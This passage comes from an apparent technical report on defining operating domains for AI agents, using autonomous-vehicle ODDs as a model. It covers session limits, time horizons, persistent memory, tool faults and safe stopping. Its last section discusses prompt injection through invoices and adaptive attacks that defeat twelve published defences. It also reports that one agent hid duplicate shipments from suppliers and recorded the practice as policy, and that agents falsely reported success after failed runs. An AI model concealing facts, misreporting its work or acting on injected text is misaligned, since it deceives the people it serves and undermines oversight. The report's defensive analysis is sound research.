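The length of a session can mean the time elapsed or the amount of text in the model's context. Notes that the agent saves complicate this further because they can remain after the session has ended and its text has left the context.

Elapsed time matters mainly because the world changes. A Vending-Bench run took five to ten hours of real time, but o3-mini got through 222 simulated days because each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. An agent that checks its stock in the morning and acts on the figure in the evening may be wrong even if it has read nothing in between. The delivery mistake was this type of error, since the agents misjudged what had happened by a certain hour. But elapsed time alone doesn't seem to make an agent perform worse, given that the leading models now keep going for a simulated year.

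The amount of text an agent sees has a separate effect. Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its history reached 30,000 tokens, the point at which the text it saw stopped growing. Haiku failed well before its history was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. With only nine averages, this is weak evidence against the idea that agents failed because their text kept growing. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson let it see 60,000 tokens of history and better when they cut this to 10,000, though results varied widely between runs.

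*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) isolated the effect of length more cleanly. Zhao gave models chains of small sums in which each step used the previous answer. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a follow-up experiment, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain had 96 steps.

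Neither model is near the frontier, and doing sums is not agent work, so these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy an office agent would lose. They do undermine the common practice of setting a limit from an agent's error rate on short tasks, because testers can't assume that rate will apply to the first part of a longer task.

The arrangement of the text can matter as much as its length. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same information either all at once or over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces, mainly because the models became less reliable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to misunderstandings between user and model, not to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026),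 in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, but note that frontier models still have the gap. A token limit would miss this effect, because a clerk who splits the accounts agent's instructions across six messages may add hardly any text.

Saved notes are meant to make up for a limited context window, but they only help if the agent uses them. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never looked at it again. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a shorter history, it didn't use its notes significantly more.

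Zhao's experiment also shows that a good handover can reduce failures. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, supplying the correct starting value, instead of letting it continue from step 24. The failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the 24-step version of the chain. But an agent that hands over its own unchecked answer would pass on any error in it.

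### What a ten-hour time horizon means

The evaluator METR introduced a widely used measure of how long a task an agent can handle in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. This time horizon is unrelated to the maximum horizon in Bensalem and colleagues' autonomy envelope, which limits how far an agent may go before a checkpoint.

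A time horizon measures a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. By that standard, an accounts agent that works through invoices for a week is repeating a ten-minute task, while an agent that spends half an hour on complex software may be doing a task that would take a person ten hours.

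An employer needs far more than 50% reliability for most work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one figure into the other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the remaining share of a radioactive substance. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

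success = 0.5^(t/h)

For a success rate *p*, this gives a maximum length of

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If *h* is ten hours and *p* is 99%, *t* is 600 minutes × 0.0145, or about 8.7 minutes. So an agent that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person ten hours reaches 99% reliability only on jobs that take a person less than nine minutes.

Measured results don't fit this formula very well. It predicts an 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR's original paper found it four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in favour of a curve with one more parameter, *k*:

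success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With *k* at 1, this is the old formula. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which suggested that the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task and falls as the agent goes on. The consequences for a ten-hour horizon are large:

| Required success rate | Longest task with a constant risk | Longest task with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
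| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | Less than 1 second |

No one gives an agent a task that takes a person less than a second, so the bottom row mainly shows how far the curve extends beyond the data. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the new curve does. He concludes that the 99% horizon is very uncertain.

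Zhao disputes that the risk falls during a task. The same curve can arise when each task has a constant risk but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 40 hours. The average success rate would be 74% for one-hour tasks and 61% for two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, the two-hour rate would be 74% squared, or 55%. Most of the early failures come from the hard tasks, and most of the later successes come from the easy ones. METR has evidence of such differences. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

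Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two attempts at a task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, it pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten leading models in the newer task set. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, it pointed to a rising risk for none of them. The test also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was false for the chains of sums.

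The formula is also less trustworthy for the shortest tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relationship between task length and difficulty for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Cutting a half-hour job down to 8.7 minutes may therefore improve reliability very little.

The horizons are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using then. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),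 the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software.

A time horizon is therefore evidence of how hard a task the agent can take on, so it belongs with the task class and is a poor basis for a session limit. A company with one narrow class of task can do better by measuring the success rate directly. METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length to estimate a 99% horizon, but an accounts office probably has thousands of old invoices it can test the agent on. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would get 300 independent invoices right in a row only about 5% of the time, so doing so is good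 evidence that the rate is at least that high. The invoices have to be typical of those the agent will handle, including the awkward ones.

### Session limits, speed and time of day

Time of day is a simple attribute for a vehicle because a clock establishes it and the car can't change it. A clock also measures a four-hour session limit, but the harness can reset that clock by starting a new session.

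Speed is a closer match in one respect, since a vehicle controls its own speed and an agent's steps determine how long its session becomes. A car that slows from 70 km/h to 40 really is travelling at 40, however, and loses nothing except time. An agent can reduce its text only by dropping or summarising some of it, and whatever caused the trouble may survive:

| What happens | What goes back to zero | What carries on |
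|---|---|---|
| A new session starts with no notes | Steps, session time and text | Changes already made to the target system |
| The harness replaces old text with a summary | Part of the text | Steps, session time and any error in the summary |
| A fresh session takes over with notes | Steps, session time and most of the text | The task, and any error in the notes |
| The agent waits overnight | Nothing | Session time, while the facts in the text grow older |

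If the harness had limited Sonnet to 350 messages in its shortest run and passed a summary to a new session, that session might have begun with the statement that the business had closed. It would have been less likely than the old session to find the mistake, because its context might not have included the supplier's email with the delivery date.

Vehicle standards have a small version of this problem. An ODD that permits heavy rain for up to two minutes needs a rule for whether a ten-second pause restarts the count. The author can solve this by specifying the interval over which to average the rainfall. An agent's text has no comparable average, so the author has to specify what a new session may inherit from earlier ones.

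For the accounts agent, the limit might be "40 invoices or four hours, whichever comes first; each new session starts from the ledger and the list of unpaid invoices, not from a summary". This copies the useful part of Zhao's handover, because the ledger records which payments the agent has made. The agent would also have to check the ledger again before each payment, since a colleague may have already paid the invoice by hand. Such a rule is much harder to write for an agent halfway through a software project. Files and test results can show what the agent has built, but its reasons for abandoning an approach may exist only in the old session's text.

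### Memory that outlasts a session

Rain that stopped an hour ago is no longer part of a car's current operational domain, even if the road is still wet. But an agent with persistent memory can keep acting on conditions that ended long ago. Suppose the purchase order lookup fails one afternoon in October, and the clerk tells the accounts agent to pay the joinery firm without checking the order. If the agent saves this as a preference, it may still be skipping the check in December, even if every session since then has stayed well within its length limit.

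The agent's own decisions can become permanent in the same way. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from its suppliers, and Andon Labs found that it had written this into its notes as policy. A single dishonest choice might have dropped out of the agent's context, but the agent will find a written policy each time it opens its notes. These notes lasted only one simulated year, whereas a company's agent could keep its notes indefinitely.

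Memory also weakens the evidence from testing. Developers usually test an agent with empty or prepared notes, and after six months of use it is working from notes that nobody tested. The model, tools and instructions may all be unchanged, so the recorded configuration gives no sign of the difference. A developer can deal with this by treating memory as an attribute with a few permitted values:

- **None:** every session starts without notes.
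- **Written by people:** the agent can read notes but not add to them.
- **Reviewed:** the agent can propose a note, and a person approves it before another session uses it.
- **Unreviewed:** the agent can save and reuse whatever it likes.

The harness can enforce the first two values by leaving out the tool that saves notes, if the agent has no other way to keep a file. If notes are reviewed, the office depends on the reviewer to notice that an exception was meant for one afternoon. An expiry date on each note and a record of who asked for it and why would help. The harness also has to save each note's secrecy and trust labels.

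An agent with no notes still has some knowledge of the past. Fable 5.2 knew about Vending-Bench from the paper, which was presumably in its training data, and limiting sessions or deleting notes would not have removed that knowledge. Testers can partly compensate by changing the names, prices and rules between tests. The accounts agent's entry might permit "reviewed notes on supplier contacts and delivery habits, for 90 days; no notes on amounts, bank accounts or approvals". Under that entry, the agent could not have saved the October exception as a note, and the clerk would have had to give it again for the next invoice.

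## Tool failures and changed interfaces: faults injected into agent tasks

The October exception began when the purchase order lookup failed for an afternoon. Tools can also reject requests because the agent has sent too many, return yesterday's figures, or change the meaning of a field overnight. The agent's tool list, instructions and task stay the same in each case, so an operating domain needs a separate entry for the state of the tools. Most of the evidence for writing that entry comes from fault injection, in which testers deliberately break part of a system and record what happens.

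### A payment with an unknown outcome

Suppose the accounts agent asks the bank to pay the joinery firm £4,200 and the call times out. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank's reply may have been lost after it made the payment. Trying again could therefore pay the firm twice, while giving up could leave the invoice unpaid.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the problem as a condition on two possible histories, *h*₁ (the bank paid) and *h*₂ (it did not). If O(*h*) is what the agent can observe after a history and A(*h*) is the set of actions that would then be safe, the agent is stuck when

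O(h₁) = O(h₂) and A(h₁) ∩ A(h₂) = ∅

The agent cannot tell the two histories apart, and no single action is safe after both. A stronger model may guess better, but no model can be sure of choosing correctly. The agent can often resolve this by asking the clerk, who can check the bank account and see what the tool failed to return.

The interface can resolve the problem by making the two histories look different, or by making one action safe after both:

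| What the interface provides | If the bank paid | If the request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Only a timeout | A retry pays twice | A retry pays once |
| A lookup by invoice number | The agent finds the payment and stops | The agent finds no payment and pays |
| A key that identifies the payment | A retry returns the original result | A retry pays once |

The lookup must distinguish a payment that failed from one that the bank is still processing. Otherwise an agent that checks too early will find nothing and pay again.

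The key in the last row is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The harness saves the key before the first attempt, and the bank stores it with the result. According to its *Idempotent requests* page, the payment company Stripe also compares the details of a repeated request with the original and returns an error if they differ, so an agent can't change the amount on a retry.

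Keys expire, however. Stripe may remove them after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a removed key as new. Lead Bank keeps its keys valid for 48 hours. If a payment times out at 5 p.m. on Friday, retrying it 64 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, could make the payment twice with either company.

Retrying with a new key causes the same problem immediately. According to *Advanced error handling*, Stripe's libraries can create keys and retry requests automatically, which protects retries within one tool call. If the model makes a second call, the library may treat it as a new payment unless the harness supplies the old key. The harness should therefore store the key in the ledger, where a later session can find it.

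An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but the agent may still not know whether the first went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the difference by replaying recorded model responses through several harnesses. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case to a new status. When a reply was lost or delayed after the action had taken effect, simple harnesses repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the action was a case change, and the target system rejected the repeat because the case had already moved.

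A harness that used saved records and keys, and checked the target after each failure, never repeated an action and always determined the outcome. Without the check, it still never repeated an action, but on Linux it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials. The full harness ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. An accounts office could probably accept that, since recovery typically took about a second or less.

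### Changing only the interface

Wang's experiments measure how much such interface features help. They use a backend that stores data, operations that change the data, and an interface that determines what the agent can see. A schedule of faults specifies what goes wrong and when. In each comparison, the task, starting data, fault and model stay the same, and only the interface differs. The table gives average results for Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol:

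| Fault | What the better interface adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The connection breaks during a call | A way to resume the same call | Recovery rises by 100 percentage points |
| The agent's software loses its running state | A saved copy of that state | Recovery rises by 100 points |
| A reply is lost after the action takes effect | Protection against repeating the action | Duplicates fall by 56.9 points |
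| Data or permissions change before the agent acts | A check of both at the moment of acting | Unsafe actions fall by 50.0 points |
| A tool reports the wrong outcome | A way to check the actual result | Wrong final reports fall by 27.8 points |

In another comparison, agents received only the relevant tools from a large catalogue. This reduced token use by about 4,000 on average without making the right tool harder to find.

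The 100-point gains show that an agent couldn't recover from these faults without the added feature, but they don't measure how often an agent would need it, because Wang designed the tests to make the faults occur. Most tests also used simulated backends. In a smaller test with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the stronger ones led to none.

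Checking the result reduced wrong final reports by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose claims of success were already cautious. Model choice can therefore substitute for some interface features, but it did not change the two recovery results.

Wang also scores reaching the goal separately from acting correctly. If an agent declines to overwrite a record that someone else has just changed, it fails to reach the goal, but its behaviour counts as correct. Developers who test an agent at the edge of its operating domain need a similar rule, or they will penalise it for stopping when it should.

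### Faults with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected single faults into multi-step tasks such as booking travel and trading shares, using six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. When a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter, the agents received an error message and treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. The second figure may overstate how often they detected the wrong value, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

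An agent can notice a fault and still fail to recover. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended with the same data 63.3% of the time, and only the missing tool clearly lowered that rate, to 39.9%. Wrong values barely affected it, partly because an agent can leave the database correct while giving the user a false figure.

Rate limits, which restrict how many requests an agent may send, make up 20% of the faults injected in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and timeouts make up another 30%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes soft rate limits, where a later retry can succeed, from hard ones, such as a suspended account. An operating domain could let the agent wait out a soft limit, but a person would have to deal with a suspended account. The faults in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* include truncated and empty replies but not complete, plausible answers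 that are wrong, the kind of fault Kraishan's agents noticed least.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic mix of faults, based on 57,240 discussions in public code repositories for agent tools that the team classified with a language model. Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the mix, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays or missing replies 9.7%. Wrong content may be more common in practice, because users can only report faults they notice. Injecting this mix cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of two open models, the one with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its score than the one with 20 billion. However, most of the faults were permanent, and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that repository discussions over-represent persistent problems, so the drop is a stress-test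 result.

### Agents that repeat what used to work

An agent's experience with a tool can make a later change to that tool more dangerous. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task with one version, then received a similar task after the service switched to the other. In one run, the calendar's "attendees" field had been renamed "guests". The current tool description listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees", as it had before. The service accepted the call and ignored the unknown field, so the event had no participants, but the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

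When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, agents without experience completed 63% of tasks. Experience with the current version of the interface raised this to 100%, but experience with the old version lowered it to 23%. Agents with outdated experience also did badly when the documentation was complete, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they reported success. The problem occurred whether the experience was kept in conversations, memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts. Success also fell as agents gained more outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

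Xu and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Added for agents with outdated experience | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% | Not reported |
| An instruction in the standing instructions to read the documentation | 29% | Not reported |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
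| An instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Of these remedies, only reading back helped much with incomplete documentation, although it more than doubled the number of model calls. In Kraishan's tests, asking two models to check whether each result was what they expected had no measurable effect. Reading back probably helped more because it requires the agent to fetch the record that the service stored, whereas an agent can follow the instruction to check by rereading the tool's reply.

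If the bank changes its amount field from pounds to pence without renaming it, the accounts agent's "4200" will pay the joinery firm £42. Reading back the payment would reveal the mistake, but the money might already have gone. Scheduling the payment for the next day would give the agent time to read it back and cancel it.

Live services also accept requests that they interpret incorrectly. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The query returned 28,417 people when it used the search terms the service expects, but none when it used "vice_president" instead of "vp". When the size range was written with a hyphen instead of a comma, the query returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit. None of these replies reported an error.

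Across 27 vendors, invalid requests produced a proper error in all 111 cases where a machine could check the rule, but failed silently in 44 of 61 cases where the rule appeared only in prose. Agents noticed 12% of the silent failures and repaired none. In one set of tests, listing the permitted terms in the machine-readable description reduced wrong terms from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. All four researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company they used to access these services, but listing the permitted terms doesn't require using Monid.

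### Failed system or changed conditions

Under J3016, a vehicle's fallback begins when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD. A lost connection could count as either. Khastgir lists connectivity among the environmental conditions, so a vehicle that needs a signal leaves its ODD when it loses the signal. But Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list an interrupted radio connection among driving failures within the ODD, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* also allows a lost connection to the remote driver to count as a system failure.

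For an agent, the most practical way to distinguish a system failure from an exit from the operating domain is by who supplies the faulty part. A fault in the developer's harness is a system failure, which the developer has to repair. If the fault is in an outside service that the operating domain requires, the agent is outside its domain, and the developer may only be able to wait or narrow the agent's work.

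| Fault | Classification | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness crashes | System failure | A monitor outside the harness |
| The bank's service is down | Outside the domain, if the domain requires the service | An error or timeout |
| The order data is stale | Outside the domain, if the domain sets a maximum age | A timestamp from the source |
| The bank's interface changes silently | Outside the domain, because developers tested the old interface | A changed tool description, or a test with a known answer |

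A silent interface change is the hardest fault to notice because the service still reports success and the outdated call matches earlier calls in the agent's memory. An outage, by contrast, interrupts the task, and stale data may carry a date.

A harness can compare each tool's description with the version that developers tested, but this could catch at most three of the seven kinds of change that Xu and colleagues used. The other four changed what a number meant without changing the description. To catch those, the harness could begin each session by scheduling a £1 payment to the company's own account, reading it back and cancelling it. If the bank had switched to pence, the scheduled payment would show as £0.01.

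Khastgir also allows a vehicle to enter a degraded mode when conditions change. The accounts agent's entry might read "order data less than one hour old; bank interface as tested and test payment correct; if either check fails, prepare payments but do not schedule them". Under this entry, the agent could have kept reading invoices when the order lookup was down in October, but the clerk could not have told it to pay without a match.

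### Where an agent can safely stop

If degraded operation isn't possible, the agent may have to stop. For a vehicle, that means reaching a minimal risk condition, but Kröger and Brettin stress that even the least risky state may be unacceptable. A car stopped in a motorway lane is one example. A remote operator must then decide whether to leave it there, move it slowly to the shoulder or return it to traffic, and moving it could make the situation worse. Kröger and Brettin found that existing regulations give almost no detail on how to make this decision.

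Agents can end up in a similar position during a data migration. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new database and deleting each one from the old database as it goes. After 6,000 records, the new database stops responding. If the agent stops, neither database is complete, and other software may look for a supplier in the wrong one. While the new database is down, the agent can't finish the migration, and it can't undo it because it can't read back the 6,000 records it has moved.

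The least risky action is probably to block other software from changing either database, record which suppliers have moved, and call a person. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) similarly allows an agent to gather evidence and isolate the problem even when it can no longer complete its original task safely. But the company may be unable to pay anyone until the databases are available again.

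Whether undoing is an option depends on the operations involved. Wang divides operations into four classes, although the experiments don't compare them:

- **Read-only:** looking up a purchase order changes nothing.
- **Reversible:** the agent can restore the previous text of a draft.
- **Compensatable:** a refund offsets a payment but leaves both in the record.
- **Irreversible:** nobody can restore a deleted file that had no backup.

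*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar classification to calculate a "reversibility ratio" from a task's available tools before the task begins. The ratio is a useful warning, but it could look reassuring for an agent that has nine lookup tools and one tool that sends irreversible payments.

Few systems can undo an agent's work automatically. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for undoing effects on the outside world were rarer still. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording every change so that software outside the model can reverse it by restoring a saved copy or taking a compensating action. It leaves open when to roll back and when to let the agent repair its own partial work. One cautious rule would be to roll back only if every tool needed for the rollback still works and nobody else has acted on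 the changes.

A procedure that the agent can interrupt is safer. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting a vehicle's ODD so that it drives only where an emergency stop would leave it at an acceptable level of risk. The equivalent entry for an agent would permit a migration only if it copies the records, leaves the old database in use and switches to the new one at the end. If no one changes the records in the meantime, stopping before the switch wastes only time. The switch remains risky, so a person should be available when it happens.

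Even a single payment needs a stopping procedure. If the accounts agent stops after a timeout and leaves the invoice marked "unpaid", the clerk may pay it again by hand when the bank has already sent the money. Before stopping, the agent should mark the invoice "payment outcome unknown" in the ledger and save the payment's key there, so that whoever takes over can check with the bank before paying.

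## Adversaries: prompt injection and the assumption of a neutral environment

Vehicle engineers write ODDs mainly for conditions that arise for reasons unrelated to the vehicle, such as rain and roadworks, and deal with attackers separately. Software agents face similar conditions, such as a bank's server timing out while an agent waits for its reply. But agent developers find it harder to deal with attackers separately, because an attack can arrive in the same text as the agent's work. For example, a fraudster can hide a sentence in an invoice, chosen because of how agents respond to it.

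### Where vehicle engineers deal with attacks

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors that engineers should consider when validating an autonomous vehicle, in four groups: the ODD, object and event detection, vehicle manoeuvres, and fault management. Withstanding an attack comes under fault management, along with deterring malicious commands and dangerous cargo. Attacks on the vehicle and attempted carjackings also appear among the events, as abnormal human behaviour. The ODD group includes terrain, weather, traffic laws, social norms, radio links and up-to-date maps, but not attackers.

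Koopman reprinted the ODD group in a blog post, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, and asked whether anything was missing. A reader suggested "a threat assessment which covers opportunities for malicious exploitation". Fault responses are the manufacturer's job, but a city or an operator also uses the ODD to decide where a vehicle may go. Moving attacks into the ODD would therefore require cities and operators to consider possible attackers before sending a vehicle somewhere.

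The vehicle standards also treat attacks separately. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended function, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. Rabe (2026) finds that the standard provides a process for identifying triggering events, the conditions that expose weaknesses like the camera's, but lacks explicit support for managing the data used in machine learning.

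ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Engineers who follow it identify what an attacker could damage or steal, trace the possible attack routes and rate how feasible each one is. They can base that rating on the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need, so they don't have to estimate how often attacks happen.

This division suits a car fairly well because many attacks reach it by a different route from the weather, such as a radio link or a manufacturer's server. Security engineers can protect those routes without changing how the car senses the road. The division is imperfect because someone can also deface a road sign. The accounts agent, however, has to read the invoice to do its job, and the fraudster's text is in that invoice.

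### What a neutral environment means

Let *F* be the set of situations in which a system fails, and *D* the probability distribution of the situations it meets. The failure rate is the probability that a situation drawn from *D* belongs to *F*. In a neutral environment, *D* does not depend on *F*. For example, the sun is equally low on a December afternoon whether or not low sun makes a car's camera fail.

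This independence makes road testing informative. If testers drive on enough December afternoons, they will meet low sun about as often as customers do, and can estimate later failures from the ones they record. Koopman and Fratrik warn engineers against ignoring combinations of conditions because they are unlikely, since a large fleet will still meet them frequently. Their warning still treats rare events as matters of chance, so that an event with a probability of one in a million per trip should happen about ten times in ten million trips.

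Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, and only a change to the design or documentation can remove their causes. On the road, a car meets the conditions that trigger such a failure largely by chance. An attacker can create those conditions deliberately. Because a language model's behavior varies from run to run, the attacker may need several attempts, but can aim each one at *F*.

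The presence of an attacker also changes how much a repair helps. In a neutral environment, halving the probability of meeting a failure halves the number of accidents. Against an attacker who guesses blindly, the same repair doubles the average number of attempts needed to cause a failure. If the attacker already has an input that works, the repair helps only if it covers that input.

The 300-invoice test suggested for session limits works only in a neutral environment. An invoice written to deceive the agent isn't typical of the old invoices in the test, and adding another 3,000 of them wouldn't change that.

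### A one per cent chance, repeated

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
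| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes approach after each failure, so the chance of success per attempt should rise. If it rose from 1% to 2% after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 78%, compared with 63% if it stayed at 1%.

Real attempts are not independent, however, which can also make the formula too pessimistic. Anthropic measured repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a system that the model operated through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach that rate. The gap is probably because some test scenarios were much easier to break than others,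 and repetition helped little against the hardest. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

A company's own records also undercount attempts, because an attacker can practise on another copy of the same model and send the company only the version that worked. If that took 200 tries, the accounts office would see only one strange email.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

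The most direct evidence on adaptive attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. They used automated attacks that adjusted to each defence, and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

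Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching allowed as few as 1% of attacks when Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark, and Data Sentinel's had reported missing almost no attacks. The adaptive results were very different:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
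|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO (for jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
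| A separate model that filters text | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contest participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants because a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. It is still a realistic measure for a public service, which may also face hundreds of attackers, any one of whom could compromise it.

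The experiment is a limited guide to everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and those attacking filters could see how confident the filter was in its decision, which a fraudster sending invoices usually can't. The rates also come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, though the filters raised more false alarms than the other defences.

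Other researchers reached similar conclusions with less effort. Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates consistently above 50%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used ordinary AI coding assistants as attackers and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON. An attacker with such an assistant may need less expertise than the contest participants had.

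This changes what a test result can establish for anyone writing an operating domain. A vehicle tester who records no failures in light rain can put an upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions. But Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can only fail to break a defence, never prove it robust. A developer who cites such a result should therefore state who tried to break the defence, for how long, and what they knew about it.

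### Injection results for frontier models

Leading models have become much harder to attack. According to Anthropic figures cited by Digital Applied (June 2026), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so the company trained an automated attacker to find harder cases.

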